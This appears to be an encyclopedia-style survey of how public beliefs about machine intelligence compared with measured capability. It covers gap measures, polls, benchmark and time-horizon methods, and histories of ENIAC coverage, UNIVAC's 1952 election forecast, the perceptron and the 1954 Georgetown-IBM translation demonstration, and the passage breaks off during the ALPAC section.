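# Public Perception of Machine Intelligence Compared with Actual Capability, 1946 to 2026

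## How beliefs about machine intelligence can be compared with measured ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or holding a conversation. People outside the field have had opinions about how clever these machines are since 1946, when newspapers presented the first electronic computers as "electronic brains". In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of American adults said they used an AI chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary language. The public has sometimes overestimated the machines and sometimes underestimated them. Governments, investors and ordinary users act on what they believe a machine can do, so a wrong belief may send money to a hopeless project or lead a patient to follow bad advice. Judging whether a belief was wrong requires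 evidence of both what people believed and what machines could do at the time.

### The gap as a signed number

The simplest way to compare belief with ability is to ask a person what share of cases they expect a machine to get right on one task, test the machine on the same task, and subtract one share from the other.

gap = believed performance − measured performance

The gap is positive when a person credits a machine with more ability than tests support (over-attribution) and negative when the person credits it with less than it has shown (under-attribution).

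Suppose Maria expects a program to answer 80% of a set of tax questions correctly, and it answers 60%. Her gap, the expected score minus the actual score, is +20 percentage points. She expects the same program to solve 40% of a set of algebra problems, and it solves 60%, so her gap on algebra is −20 points. Her average gap is zero, even though she was wrong by 20 points on both tasks. Researchers therefore need to report the gap for each task separately.

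Researchers have used much the same idea under other names. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a mathematical model of a worker who uses AI, has one number for how well the AI's scale actually translates into performance and another for how well the worker thinks it does. It calls the two kinds of mismatch over-perception and under-perception. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, measured a related gap among participants who worked through four problems and could consult ChatGPT. On the hardest problem, 13.0% of them answered correctly, and perceived correctness exceeded actual correctness by 80.8 percentage points. However, the perceived share covers only the people who consulted ChatGPT, about half of the participants on that problem, while the actual share covers everyone who tried it. Participants were also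 judging answers they had reached with the program's help, rather than the program itself.

Subtracting a system's test score from people's rating of it also creates a statistical problem. Test scores are partly luck, so an unlucky low score widens the gap even if people's beliefs stay the same. When gaps are plotted against scores, the weakest systems tend to look the most overrated, partly because the score is on both axes. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which compares Canadian adults' ratings of their own skills with their test results, drops the difference score for this reason. The same caution applies to tests of machines.

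### Evidence about what people believed

Polls are the most direct evidence of what people believe about machine intelligence, but they rarely produce a number that can be compared with measured ability. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that her team asks about broad attitudes and avoids technical terms, because a phrase like "recognises patterns in data" would confuse many respondents. This is sensible, but it yields answers that cannot be compared with an error rate, such as the 63% of Americans who told Pew in 2026 that AI is advancing too quickly. Polls can also record beliefs that people do not hold. When Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit people personally, a third of the public chose "not sure", an option Pew often offers. Without that option, many of them would have been pushed into giving an answer they did not believe.

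For the decades before regular polling on computers, historians turn to press coverage. They use content analysis, which means counting and classifying the words, images or claims in that coverage. For example, they might count how many articles call a computer a brain or predict a translating machine within five years. Other researchers can repeat the count, but it records only what editors printed. Readers may have taken a headline as a joke, and a bold claim in an article may come from the machine's manufacturer, with the reporter doubting it in the next paragraph. Inferring what the public believed therefore requires other evidence.

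The remaining kind of evidence is behaviour, especially reliance, which means acting on a machine's output. Over-reliance is acting on it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. Behaviour can reveal things that people do not report about themselves. In the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), the average prediction was that people would use AI on 33% of the tasks, but they used it on 47%. On the easy versions, the prediction was 20% and the actual rate was 38%.

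It is hard to infer what people believe about a program's ability from whether they use it. Someone may use a program she thinks is mediocre because it is quick, or avoid one she thinks is excellent. When Pew asked Americans who do not use chatbots for their major reasons, 60% cited lack of interest, 54% worry about their personal information, and 45% distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. Much of this non-use is therefore not evidence that people underestimate what chatbots can do.

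Beliefs about a system's ability can also change when the ability itself does not. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people expected human-like interfaces to be more capable than machine-like ones, and other work in which an early failure led users to underestimate a system. The best-known example is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to think a program understands because its replies resemble a person's.

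### Measures of what machines can do

The chess rating is the oldest of the common capability measures. Under the Elo system, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 76% over many games, with a draw counting as half a win. The measure is repeatable and hard to fake, but it holds only within the group of players whose games produced it. A rating that a program earned against other programs may not mean the same as an equal rating earned against people. The rating also measures only chess ability. A newspaper reader who concluded from a champion program's rating that computers could now reason about politics was attributing too much to the program, even if the rating was accurate.

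An error rate is the share of cases a system gets wrong. For speech recognition, engineers add up the words the system misheard, missed or inserted and divide by the number of words spoken. The result depends heavily on the test material, since a system that does well on studio recordings may do badly in a noisy street. A useless system can also have a low error rate. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" has an error rate of 1%.

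A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. It can hardly distinguish between systems when they all score near 0% or all score near 100%. Equal gains in score also do not represent equal gains in ability, since the last few questions may be far harder than the rest.

Leaked questions distort the comparison more. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that text may include the test questions with their answers. The score then reflects memory as well as skill, which can reverse the sign of the measured gap between belief and ability. In another invented case, a model would get 60% on fresh questions but gets 80% on a leaked test. A user who expects 60% is right, but compared with the published score she looks like an under-attributor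 by 20 points. A milder version of the problem can arise without a leak, because developers can train a model on any kind of task that a computer can grade. A main contributor to the task-length measure described below wrote in a note for METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley, that this makes it hard to build gradable tests that do not overstate real-world performance.

METR's own measure puts ability in terms of human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has the AI system attempt the same tasks, six runs for each. The chance *p* that the system succeeds falls as the human time *t* grows, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

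log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α is larger for stronger systems, and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). This is the system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would finish in half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023.

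This measure is easy to misread because minutes and hours feel familiar. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI systems usually finish much faster. They also fail half their attempts at tasks of that length, so a manager cannot hand over every job shorter than the horizon. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

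Some of the uncertainty in METR's time horizons comes from the human completion times. METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people who set the times are a small and biased sample. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend therefore deserves more confidence than any one model's horizon. The trend should still be interpreted with care, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI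 systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An index merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Capabilities Index, the research group combined 41 of them, which allows comparisons over periods long enough for any single test to wear out. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the expected score depends on the difference between them:

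expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each benchmark's slope, α, sets how sharply scores change around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, about 145, but different slopes. A model at 150 on the index should score 72% on the benchmark with the steeper slope and 59% on the one with the shallower slope.

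Epoch set the scale of its index by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scoring other models relative to them. People do not form beliefs about AI in index points, so the index can show that models improved between two polls but cannot by itself show whether people overrated the models.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

Many polls and headlines have been about whether machines can think, but there is no measurement to compare that belief with. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, organise the field's history around the question of what kind of thing intelligence would have to be for a machine to have it, and observe that researchers have answered it differently at different times. People may also stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect. Polls about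 thinking machines are still good evidence about attitudes, but they show that people overestimate machines only when the belief implies something testable, such as that the machine will give correct medical advice.

Expert opinion cannot replace a missing measurement of ability. It is separate from both public belief and measured ability, can be wrong in either direction, and needs checking against tests just as public belief does. Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts alongside the public and found that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. These gaps do not show that the public underrates AI, because the answers are forecasts about society, and a person could expect the worst precisely because they think the machines are extremely capable. Yam also pointed out that the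 experts work in the industry, and that people who expected harm may have left it or never joined. Experts also disagree among themselves.

AI capability is also uneven, with systems succeeding at some hard tasks and failing at others that people find easy. A METR author reports that time horizons for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links part of this unevenness to training, because the speed-up it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time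 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in November 2026, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

People tend to expect a machine's abilities to come together as a colleague's do. They assume that someone who can write difficult software can also judge an argument or read a screen. When a system's abilities are uneven, this expectation leads the same person to overrate some and underrate others. A user who has watched a chatbot write a working program overrates its judgement, and one who has watched it miscount the letters in a word underrates its programming. Maria's two gaps between belief and measured ability arise in this way, and a single question about how capable she thinks AI is would hide both.

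Survey respondents may have different things in mind when asked about "AI". In October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* asked 500 American adults whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% among those who had also considered society. Second Raven concludes that the frame determined the answer, but the design cannot establish this because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to think about society. The results do show that a single percentage can combine answers from people who were considering quite different questions.

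Survey results about AI are harder to compare over many years because both the question wording and people's idea of AI can change. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025 and was 48% in February 2026. Until 2026 the question opened with a sentence describing AI as learning human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew then dropped the sentence, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) marks the latest figure with an asterisk. The share could have barely changed in the last year, or the new wording could have hidden a change. Even with constant wording, people's idea of AI may have moved from speech recognition to chatbots since 2022. When Pew asked in 2026 what comes to mind first when people think of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Pew had not asked this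 before, so there are no 2022 figures for comparison.

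## 1946 to 1962: electronic brains in the newspapers

The first computer that most Americans read about was ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, which the US Army unveiled in February 1946. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert had built it at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the team, ran the demonstration for reporters. ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second, then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. The same calculation took a person with a desk calculator about three days and the best mechanical device about 30 minutes.

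The engineers also staged the demonstration for effect. According to Kleiman's (2022) book on the six women who programmed ENIAC, Eckert switched off the room lights for an audience of scientists on 15 February, and the guests saw only the machine's small lamps flickering as it calculated a shell's trajectory. Nobody introduced the programmers, who had spent thousands of hours learning the machine and setting up that calculation, so the audience did not see how much work it had required.

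### The headlines and the corrections

The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin announced an electronic brain that "Thinks Faster than Einstein", and the Boston Post captioned its picture "No problem too tough for Robot". Other papers were calmer, such as The New York Times, whose headline described an electronic computer that flashed answers and might speed engineering.

Several headlines credited ENIAC with 100 years of work in two hours. The figure came from a War Department press release (1946). According to the release, ENIAC's first problem would have taken trained people 100 man-years. The machine and its staff finished it in two weeks, but the electronics ran for only two hours. People spent the rest of the time reviewing results and handling the details of operation. ENIAC was about 2,600 times faster measured by the two weeks, and 100,000 times faster if the two hours are compared with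 100 working years of 2,000 hours each. The headlines were accurate about the circuits but gave a poor idea of how long a scientist would wait for an answer.

*ENIAC*, by the computer scientist Dianne Martin (1995), analyzes the content of this coverage using only the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Martin chose headlines because earlier research had stressed their influence on readers. She recorded the nouns that named the machine, the adjectives that described it and the verbs that described its actions. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

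Martin found the articles among the court papers of a lawsuit over the computer patents and assumed they were representative. She prints examples of each type but no totals, so her study cannot show how common the brain headlines were. She lists eight examples under "brain", one of which uses "brain child" to mean the invention, and eleven under "calculator or computer", some of which are also excited in tone.

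The headlines also leave out much of what the articles explained. The New York Journal-American's story about an Army "Robot Brain" included the War Department's caution that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking. Time's *Eniac* called the machine a mechanical brain, then explained that it did nothing mysterious, since even the most complicated problem breaks down into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

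The builders and their sponsors tried from the start to correct the impression that these machines were brains. The War Department wrote that ENIAC could not do creative thinking and that engineers and mathematicians would matter more than ever, because somebody had to analyse each problem and set up the steps. Mauchly made the same point in the Baltimore Sun, in words almost identical to the Army's release. In October 1946 he told a school pupil who had written to him that a calculating machine knows arithmetic but not algebra, so a person must first decide what arithmetic it should do. The British physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote to the London Times to object to its headline "An Electronic Brain". Alan Turing, who was designing a British computer called ACE, rejected the idea that it could completely replace the human brain, in an article whose headline called the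 machine a brain.

These corrections had little effect on the vocabulary. In November 1946, within days of the headline that annoyed Hartree, a British government department announced ACE as a "New Automatic Brain". A year later a Philadelphia paper reported that a new British robot brain made the American ones look like morons.

The officials who urged caution also made promises, and the Army was responsible for overstating ENIAC's ability to forecast the weather. The War Department's release called ENIAC a "mathematical robot" and predicted accurate long-range forecasts, with the weather at any spot in an area available almost instantly. In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney used ENIAC for the first computed weather forecasts, and it needed about 24 hours to compute each 24-hour forecast.

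Some specialists used the language of brains deliberately. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* traces it to John von Neumann, the mathematician whose 1945 design set the pattern for later computers. He called its logic circuits "neurons" and its storage "memory", though he avoided calling a computer a brain. Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, did call computers brains. His *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), the first popular book on computers, counted a machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and controlled the order of its operations flexibly. A home-made device with two light bulbs and some relays met this definition. The "brain" headlines were correct by Berkeley's definition, but a reader who took the word to mean a human brain would have expected far more than ENIAC could do.

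### What readers concluded

Martin argues that the 1946 headlines shaped public belief for decades, first by raising expectations and then, when computers disappointed, by creating distrust. Her main evidence about belief comes from surveys between 1963 and 1991, in which a significant number of people still agreed with statements such as one that computers can think as humans do.

The surveys show that the belief existed but not where it came from. The earliest took place 17 years after the ENIAC announcement, and by then people had also encountered computers in films, advertisements and Berkeley's book. Editors may have chosen the word "brain" because readers already thought of calculation as brainwork, in which case the headlines reflected that belief as much as they created it. Some headlines were plainly jokes, such as the New York Post's "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet".

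Martin cites research by Joseph Klapper that treated the press as a contributing cause of public attitudes, not the primary one. That is a safer reading of her evidence than her own conclusion. Few people could see a computer for themselves in 1946, so newspapers probably influenced what they imagined, but nobody compared readers of the sensational stories with people who had not read them. Her evidence that the public later became disillusioned is even weaker, because it includes a 1971 New York Times article on how computer users felt, which is also press coverage.

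By 1950, coverage had become more argumentative. Time's cover of 23 January showed Harvard's new Mark III computer as a one-eyed naval officer above the question "Can man build a superman?", according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for *Time Magazine cover with Harvard Mark III*. The story inside, *The Thinking Machine*, introduced an older Harvard machine as "a priestess of science", but also pointed out that mathematicians usually took much longer to prepare a problem than the machine took to solve it.

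The experts Time consulted disagreed, and readers had no way to test either position. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), expected automatic factories to devalue the human brain as steam power had devalued the arm. Howard Aiken, who built the Harvard computers, said the machines had a rudimentary form of every attribute of thought except imagination, which he admitted he could not define.

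### A forecast that its makers doubted

For election night in 1952, the television network CBS arranged for a UNIVAC, a computer made by Remington Rand, to forecast the contest between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. The forecast could be checked against the result. The computer compared the early returns with how votes had come in during past elections. The final polls pointed to a close race, and broadcasters remembered that forecasters had wrongly predicted a win for Thomas Dewey in 1948.

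In the popular version of what followed, UNIVAC predicted the landslide early, CBS refused to believe it, and the prediction proved correct. Ira Chinoy, a former newspaper reporter who spent years studying the episode, calls this a "cartoon-like version" in the University of Maryland's *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*. His dissertation, *Battle of the Brains* (Chinoy, 2010), compares the participants' accounts with recordings of the broadcast.

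With about 3.4 million votes counted, UNIVAC forecast 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson. It put the odds of an Eisenhower victory at 100 to 1 or better. Some surviving copies of the printout show "00 to 1" because the programmers had not allowed for three-digit odds. Remington Rand's own team in Philadelphia held the forecast back. They were tired, had expected a close race, and had not had time to test the whole procedure on earlier elections. They set the computer to disregard much of the data on past trends and ran it again.

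Viewers therefore saw a different series of forecasts. At about 10:30 p.m. UNIVAC gave Eisenhower 314 electoral votes to 217. An hour later, when nearly every other sign pointed to a large Eisenhower win, it predicted 24 states for each candidate and odds of only 8 to 7 for Eisenhower. Before midnight the odds were back at 100 to 1 in his favor. At about 12:30 a.m. Arthur Draper of Remington Rand told the audience about the forecast they had not seen and said his team should have had the nerve to believe it.

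Eisenhower won by 442 electoral votes to 89, so the suppressed forecast was off by only four. On electoral votes, this was a clear case of under-attribution. The forecast was less accurate on the popular vote. It gave Eisenhower about 33 million votes to Stevenson's 19 million, or 63% of their combined total, but he received about 55%. A forecast can miss the popular vote by that much and still come close on electoral votes, because a candidate takes all of a state's electors however narrowly he wins it.

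The claim that the computer was ahead of the human analysts is also doubtful. Most accounts put the suppressed forecast at 8:30 p.m., but Chinoy notes that CBS was then showing only about 1.2 million votes, and the count did not pass 3 million until shortly before 9:15. By then the pollster Samuel Lubell had already told CBS radio listeners that Eisenhower would break the Democrats' hold on the South. The UNIVAC team had received wrong vote counts for Massachusetts all night, so the computer forecast that Stevenson would probably carry the state, which he lost.

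Given what they knew, the Remington Rand team had good reason to hesitate. Nobody had tried the program on past elections, so its accuracy was unknown, and one good result would not have established it. The episode also counts against the idea that six years of "brain" headlines had led people to defer to computers. The CBS commentator Eric Sevareid told viewers he was delighted that the machine had been wrong for a while.

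After election night in 1952, CBS relied on the computer more in the 1954 congressional elections. According to Time's *Counting the Votes*, UNIVAC first forecast Democratic majorities of 64 seats in the House and 23 in the Senate, then suddenly forecast that the Republicans would win the House. Charles Collingwood, the correspondent in charge of the computer on both nights, considered intervening but didn't because the experts had been wrong in 1952. The forecast had changed because a teletype operator swapped the two parties' figures. The Democrats won the House by 29 seats and the Senate by one.

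### Why manufacturers denied that machines think

The brain image helped computer makers get attention. CBS had advertised UNIVAC as an electronic brain that worked faster than people could think, and the Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024) attributes the spread of the familiar election story to a Remington Rand publicity campaign. The same image was awkward for salesmen trying to persuade office managers whose staff feared for their jobs.

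Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports that the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases in IBM's archives that reflected this fear. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that nobody pays him to think, because the firm has an electronic brain for that. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, a computer sends dismissal notices to a television network's entire research department and to the network's head. The industry responded with a public relations campaign, including testimony to Congress, to dispel the idea that electronic brains destroy jobs.

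Computers of the period were less alarming than the cartoons made them look. Yood found that office automation in the 1950s was mostly limited to simple tasks such as payroll. A 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies counted nine layoffs among 2,800 employees affected by a new computer. That count understates the effect on jobs, because some companies moved workers to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. Yood suggests that the image of the computer as a brain was perhaps the biggest reason computers took so long to reach their potential in offices. He also cites immature technology, the difficulty of programming business decisions and senior managers' refusal to give up control of their data, which seem sufficient to explain much of the delay.

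IBM had a particular difficulty because its own researchers were writing programs that looked intelligent. Arthur Samuel's program learned to play checkers, and Herbert Gelernter's proved theorems in geometry. According to Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), shareholders asked why the company was paying for such frivolous work, and marketing staff warned that "thinking machines" frightened customers. An internal report of about 1960 recommended that IBM end its broad support for artificial intelligence. The company did so, and its representatives stressed that computers do only what people tell them to do.

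On this account, the same commercial worry produced both the slogan and IBM's retreat from the research, so the slogan did not cause the retreat. The story relies heavily on the memories of people involved, and IBM did not abandon every such project. At the 1962 Seattle World's Fair it showed a machine that recognised 16 spoken words. The story is still the best evidence from this period that public misjudgement, or a company's fear of it, changed what researchers could work on.

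The slogan that computers do "only what people tell them" was misleading. Samuel reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. A customer who took the slogan to mean that a program could never outdo its author would have underestimated computers.

### The perceptron

The best-known learning machine of the period was the perceptron, designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. It learned to recognise shapes from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The version below leaves out the middle layer of Rosenblatt's design, which received the sensors' signals through fixed random wiring.

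A perceptron views a picture through a set of light sensors. Sensor *i* gives a number *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the sensor detects a mark and 0 if it does not. Each sensor also has a weight *wᵢ*, which says how strongly its signal counts for or against the answer 1. The machine adds up the weights of the sensors that detect a mark and compares the total with a threshold θ:

answer = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* > θ, and 0 otherwise

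Learning consists of changing the weights. After each picture a trainer supplies the correct answer *t*, and the machine applies one rule to every weight:

new *wᵢ* = old *wᵢ* + (*t* − answer) × *xᵢ*

When the answer is right, *t* − answer is zero and the weights don't change. When the answer is 0 but should be 1, the weight of every sensor that detected a mark goes up by one. When the answer is 1 but should be 0, those weights go down by one. Sensors that detected nothing keep their weights because their *xᵢ* is zero.

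Suppose a perceptron has a left sensor and a right sensor, and must output 1 for a card marked on the left and 0 for a card marked on the right. The threshold is 0, and the weights start at arbitrary values of −1 and 2.

| Card | Weights before (left, right) | Total | Answer | Correct answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 2 |
| Right | 0, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
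| Left | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Right | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Left | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Right | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |

After four mistakes the perceptron sorts both cards correctly, although no one has programmed it with a definition of "left". By 1962 Rosenblatt and others had proved that the rule always finds weights that solve the problem after a finite number of corrections, if such weights exist.

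For some simple problems no such weights exist. Suppose the two-sensor machine should answer 1 when exactly one sensor detects a mark. A blank card must give 0, so θ cannot be negative. Each sensor alone must give 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be larger than θ. Because θ is not negative, their sum is also larger than θ, so the machine wrongly answers 1 when both sensors detect a mark. More training cannot help. A middle layer can solve this problem, but Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that perceptrons with such a layer had serious limits too.

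On 7 July 1958, the Office of Naval Research, which supported the work, showed reporters a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 computer. After 50 attempts, the perceptron could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, a task about as simple as the one in the table.

The next day's New York Times carried a wire report that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Later perceptrons were expected to recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech from one language to another. Rosenblatt told the reporters that his machine would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that perceptrons might travel to the planets as mechanical explorers. Few episodes in the period show so large a gap between what a machine had publicly demonstrated and what people expected of it.

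### Scientists as the source of the claims

In 1946 Mauchly and Hartree had asked newspapers to tone down their language, but in 1958 the most extravagant claims came from the machine's designer, Rosenblatt, and the agency funding it. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt blamed the press, complaining that it had handled the announcement with the discretion of a pack of happy bloodhounds and citing a headline about a Navy-designed Frankenstein monster. Reporters certainly made what they heard more dramatic. But the Times attributed the remarks about planets and a thinking brain to Rosenblatt himself, and reporters were unlikely to know enough about learning machines to correct him.

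The economist Herbert Simon, whose forecasts about chess became notorious, made a similar claim early in 1956, when he told his students that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine. *Conjoined Twins* notes that Simon meant something narrower than Berkeley had, because he counted proving a theorem as thought but not running a payroll. His claim was therefore closer to being testable, though the program still existed only on paper.

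Martin contrasts journalists who exaggerated with scientists who tried to restrain them. *Imagining the thinking machine* disputes this contrast, using a content analysis of *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from 1950 to 1975. From about 1,240 articles in *Scientific American* and 600 in *New Scientist*, it selected about 100 each for close reading. Many of the writers were researchers, and they too compared computers with brains and described current failures as problems that would be solved in the future. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny wrote in *Scientific American* that one could conceive of a mechanical counterpart for every human activity.

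The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their evidence comes mostly from different years. Martin's corrections come mostly from the builders of ENIAC and ACE in 1946, when the machines were calculators and their designers wanted people to understand what they were for. The magazine articles come from later years, when some researchers were trying to imitate thought and needed others to believe that it was possible. Those magazines also published sceptics such as the physicist Louis Ridenour, who calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. *Imagining the thinking machine* argues that such objections helped keep the idea in public view, because a dispute attracts more attention than a settled question.

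By about 1960, magazines and television were passing the researchers' expectations on to a mass audience. *Life*'s 1961 feature "The Machines Are Taking Over", quoted at length in Rough Type's *The machines are taking over*, said that the perceptron could "learn things by itself" by studying its environment. But the learning rule in the table needs a person to supply the right answer each time. In CBS's *The Thinking Machine*, a television film from about the same time, one scientist refused to agree that machines think until he saw one produce something genuinely new. Another confidently expected laboratories to produce a machine not far from the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. The film presented both men as experts, and its presenter told viewers only that scientists disagreed.

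## 1954 to 1974: translation, chess and the promises made to funders

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. The operator knew no Russian, and the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The story made the front pages the next morning, and for most readers it was the first news of an "electronic brain" doing anything other than arithmetic. Government funding followed, as did an evaluation of what it had produced.

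### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert, who had organised the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, ran the machine translation project from Georgetown University with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. Dostert had attended the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than theory. The linguist Paul Garvin wrote the six translation rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM turned them into instructions for the IBM 701 computer. The dictionary had 250 entries, some whole words and others only stems or endings.

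Each entry held one or two English equivalents and some code numbers, which determined the rule to apply and the neighbouring entry to check. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructs the steps for the Russian word *ugla*, "of an angle". The program split it into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The stem had two equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and a code that sent the program to the ending to choose between them. The ending carried the code for the second equivalent, so the program chose "angle". The ending itself could be translated as "of" or left untranslated. The program looked back for a code that would have suppressed the "of", found none, and put "of" in front of "angle".

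No rule in the Georgetown-IBM program used context beyond the neighbouring item, and no dictionary entry had more than two translations. Garvin (1967) acknowledged in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* that where the right choice needed a rule the program lacked, he had put a translation that suited the test sentence into the dictionary. For example, Russian has no words for "the" and "a", and deciding where English needs them is hard, so the dictionary listed both "quality" and "the quality" as translations of one Russian word. The test sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

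Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". Hutchins thinks that with more vocabulary the program could have translated other sentences that followed the same patterns. The sentences on general topics, which newspapers quoted most because readers could judge them, depended on dictionary entries written specially for the demonstration.

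The demonstration was selective, but the program did produce the English by applying its rules. The reports all mentioned the 250 words and six rules, and Dostert compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. Readers could not know how the difficulty would grow with the size of the vocabulary. Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that about 100 might cover scientific and technical literature in general. He also predicted that within five years, or perhaps three, electronic translation in important fields of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact".

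That forecast came from IBM's press release, which many papers copied word for word. The Christian Science Monitor added that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate all languages within a few years. Earl Ubell of the New York Herald Tribune wrote that the machine would eventually cope with text about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework. This prediction was probably his own, since no other paper reported anything like it. Most of the exaggeration of the machine's abilities, though, came from its builders, as it would with the perceptron four years later.

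Other researchers disliked the publicity, but it brought in money. The CIA gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million. Reports of the demonstration also reached the Soviet Union, where the KGB supported a rival project that had a small English-to-Russian prototype by 1956. Meanwhile, the enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

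### How ALPAC tested machine translation

By 1963 the three American sponsors of machine translation research, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, wanted independent advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included two former researchers who had lost faith in the field.

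ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) begins by reporting that the demand for translation was easy to meet. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words and delivered 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force had a working machine system, but people had to correct its output. The corrected text cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overheads, and took 109 days on average.

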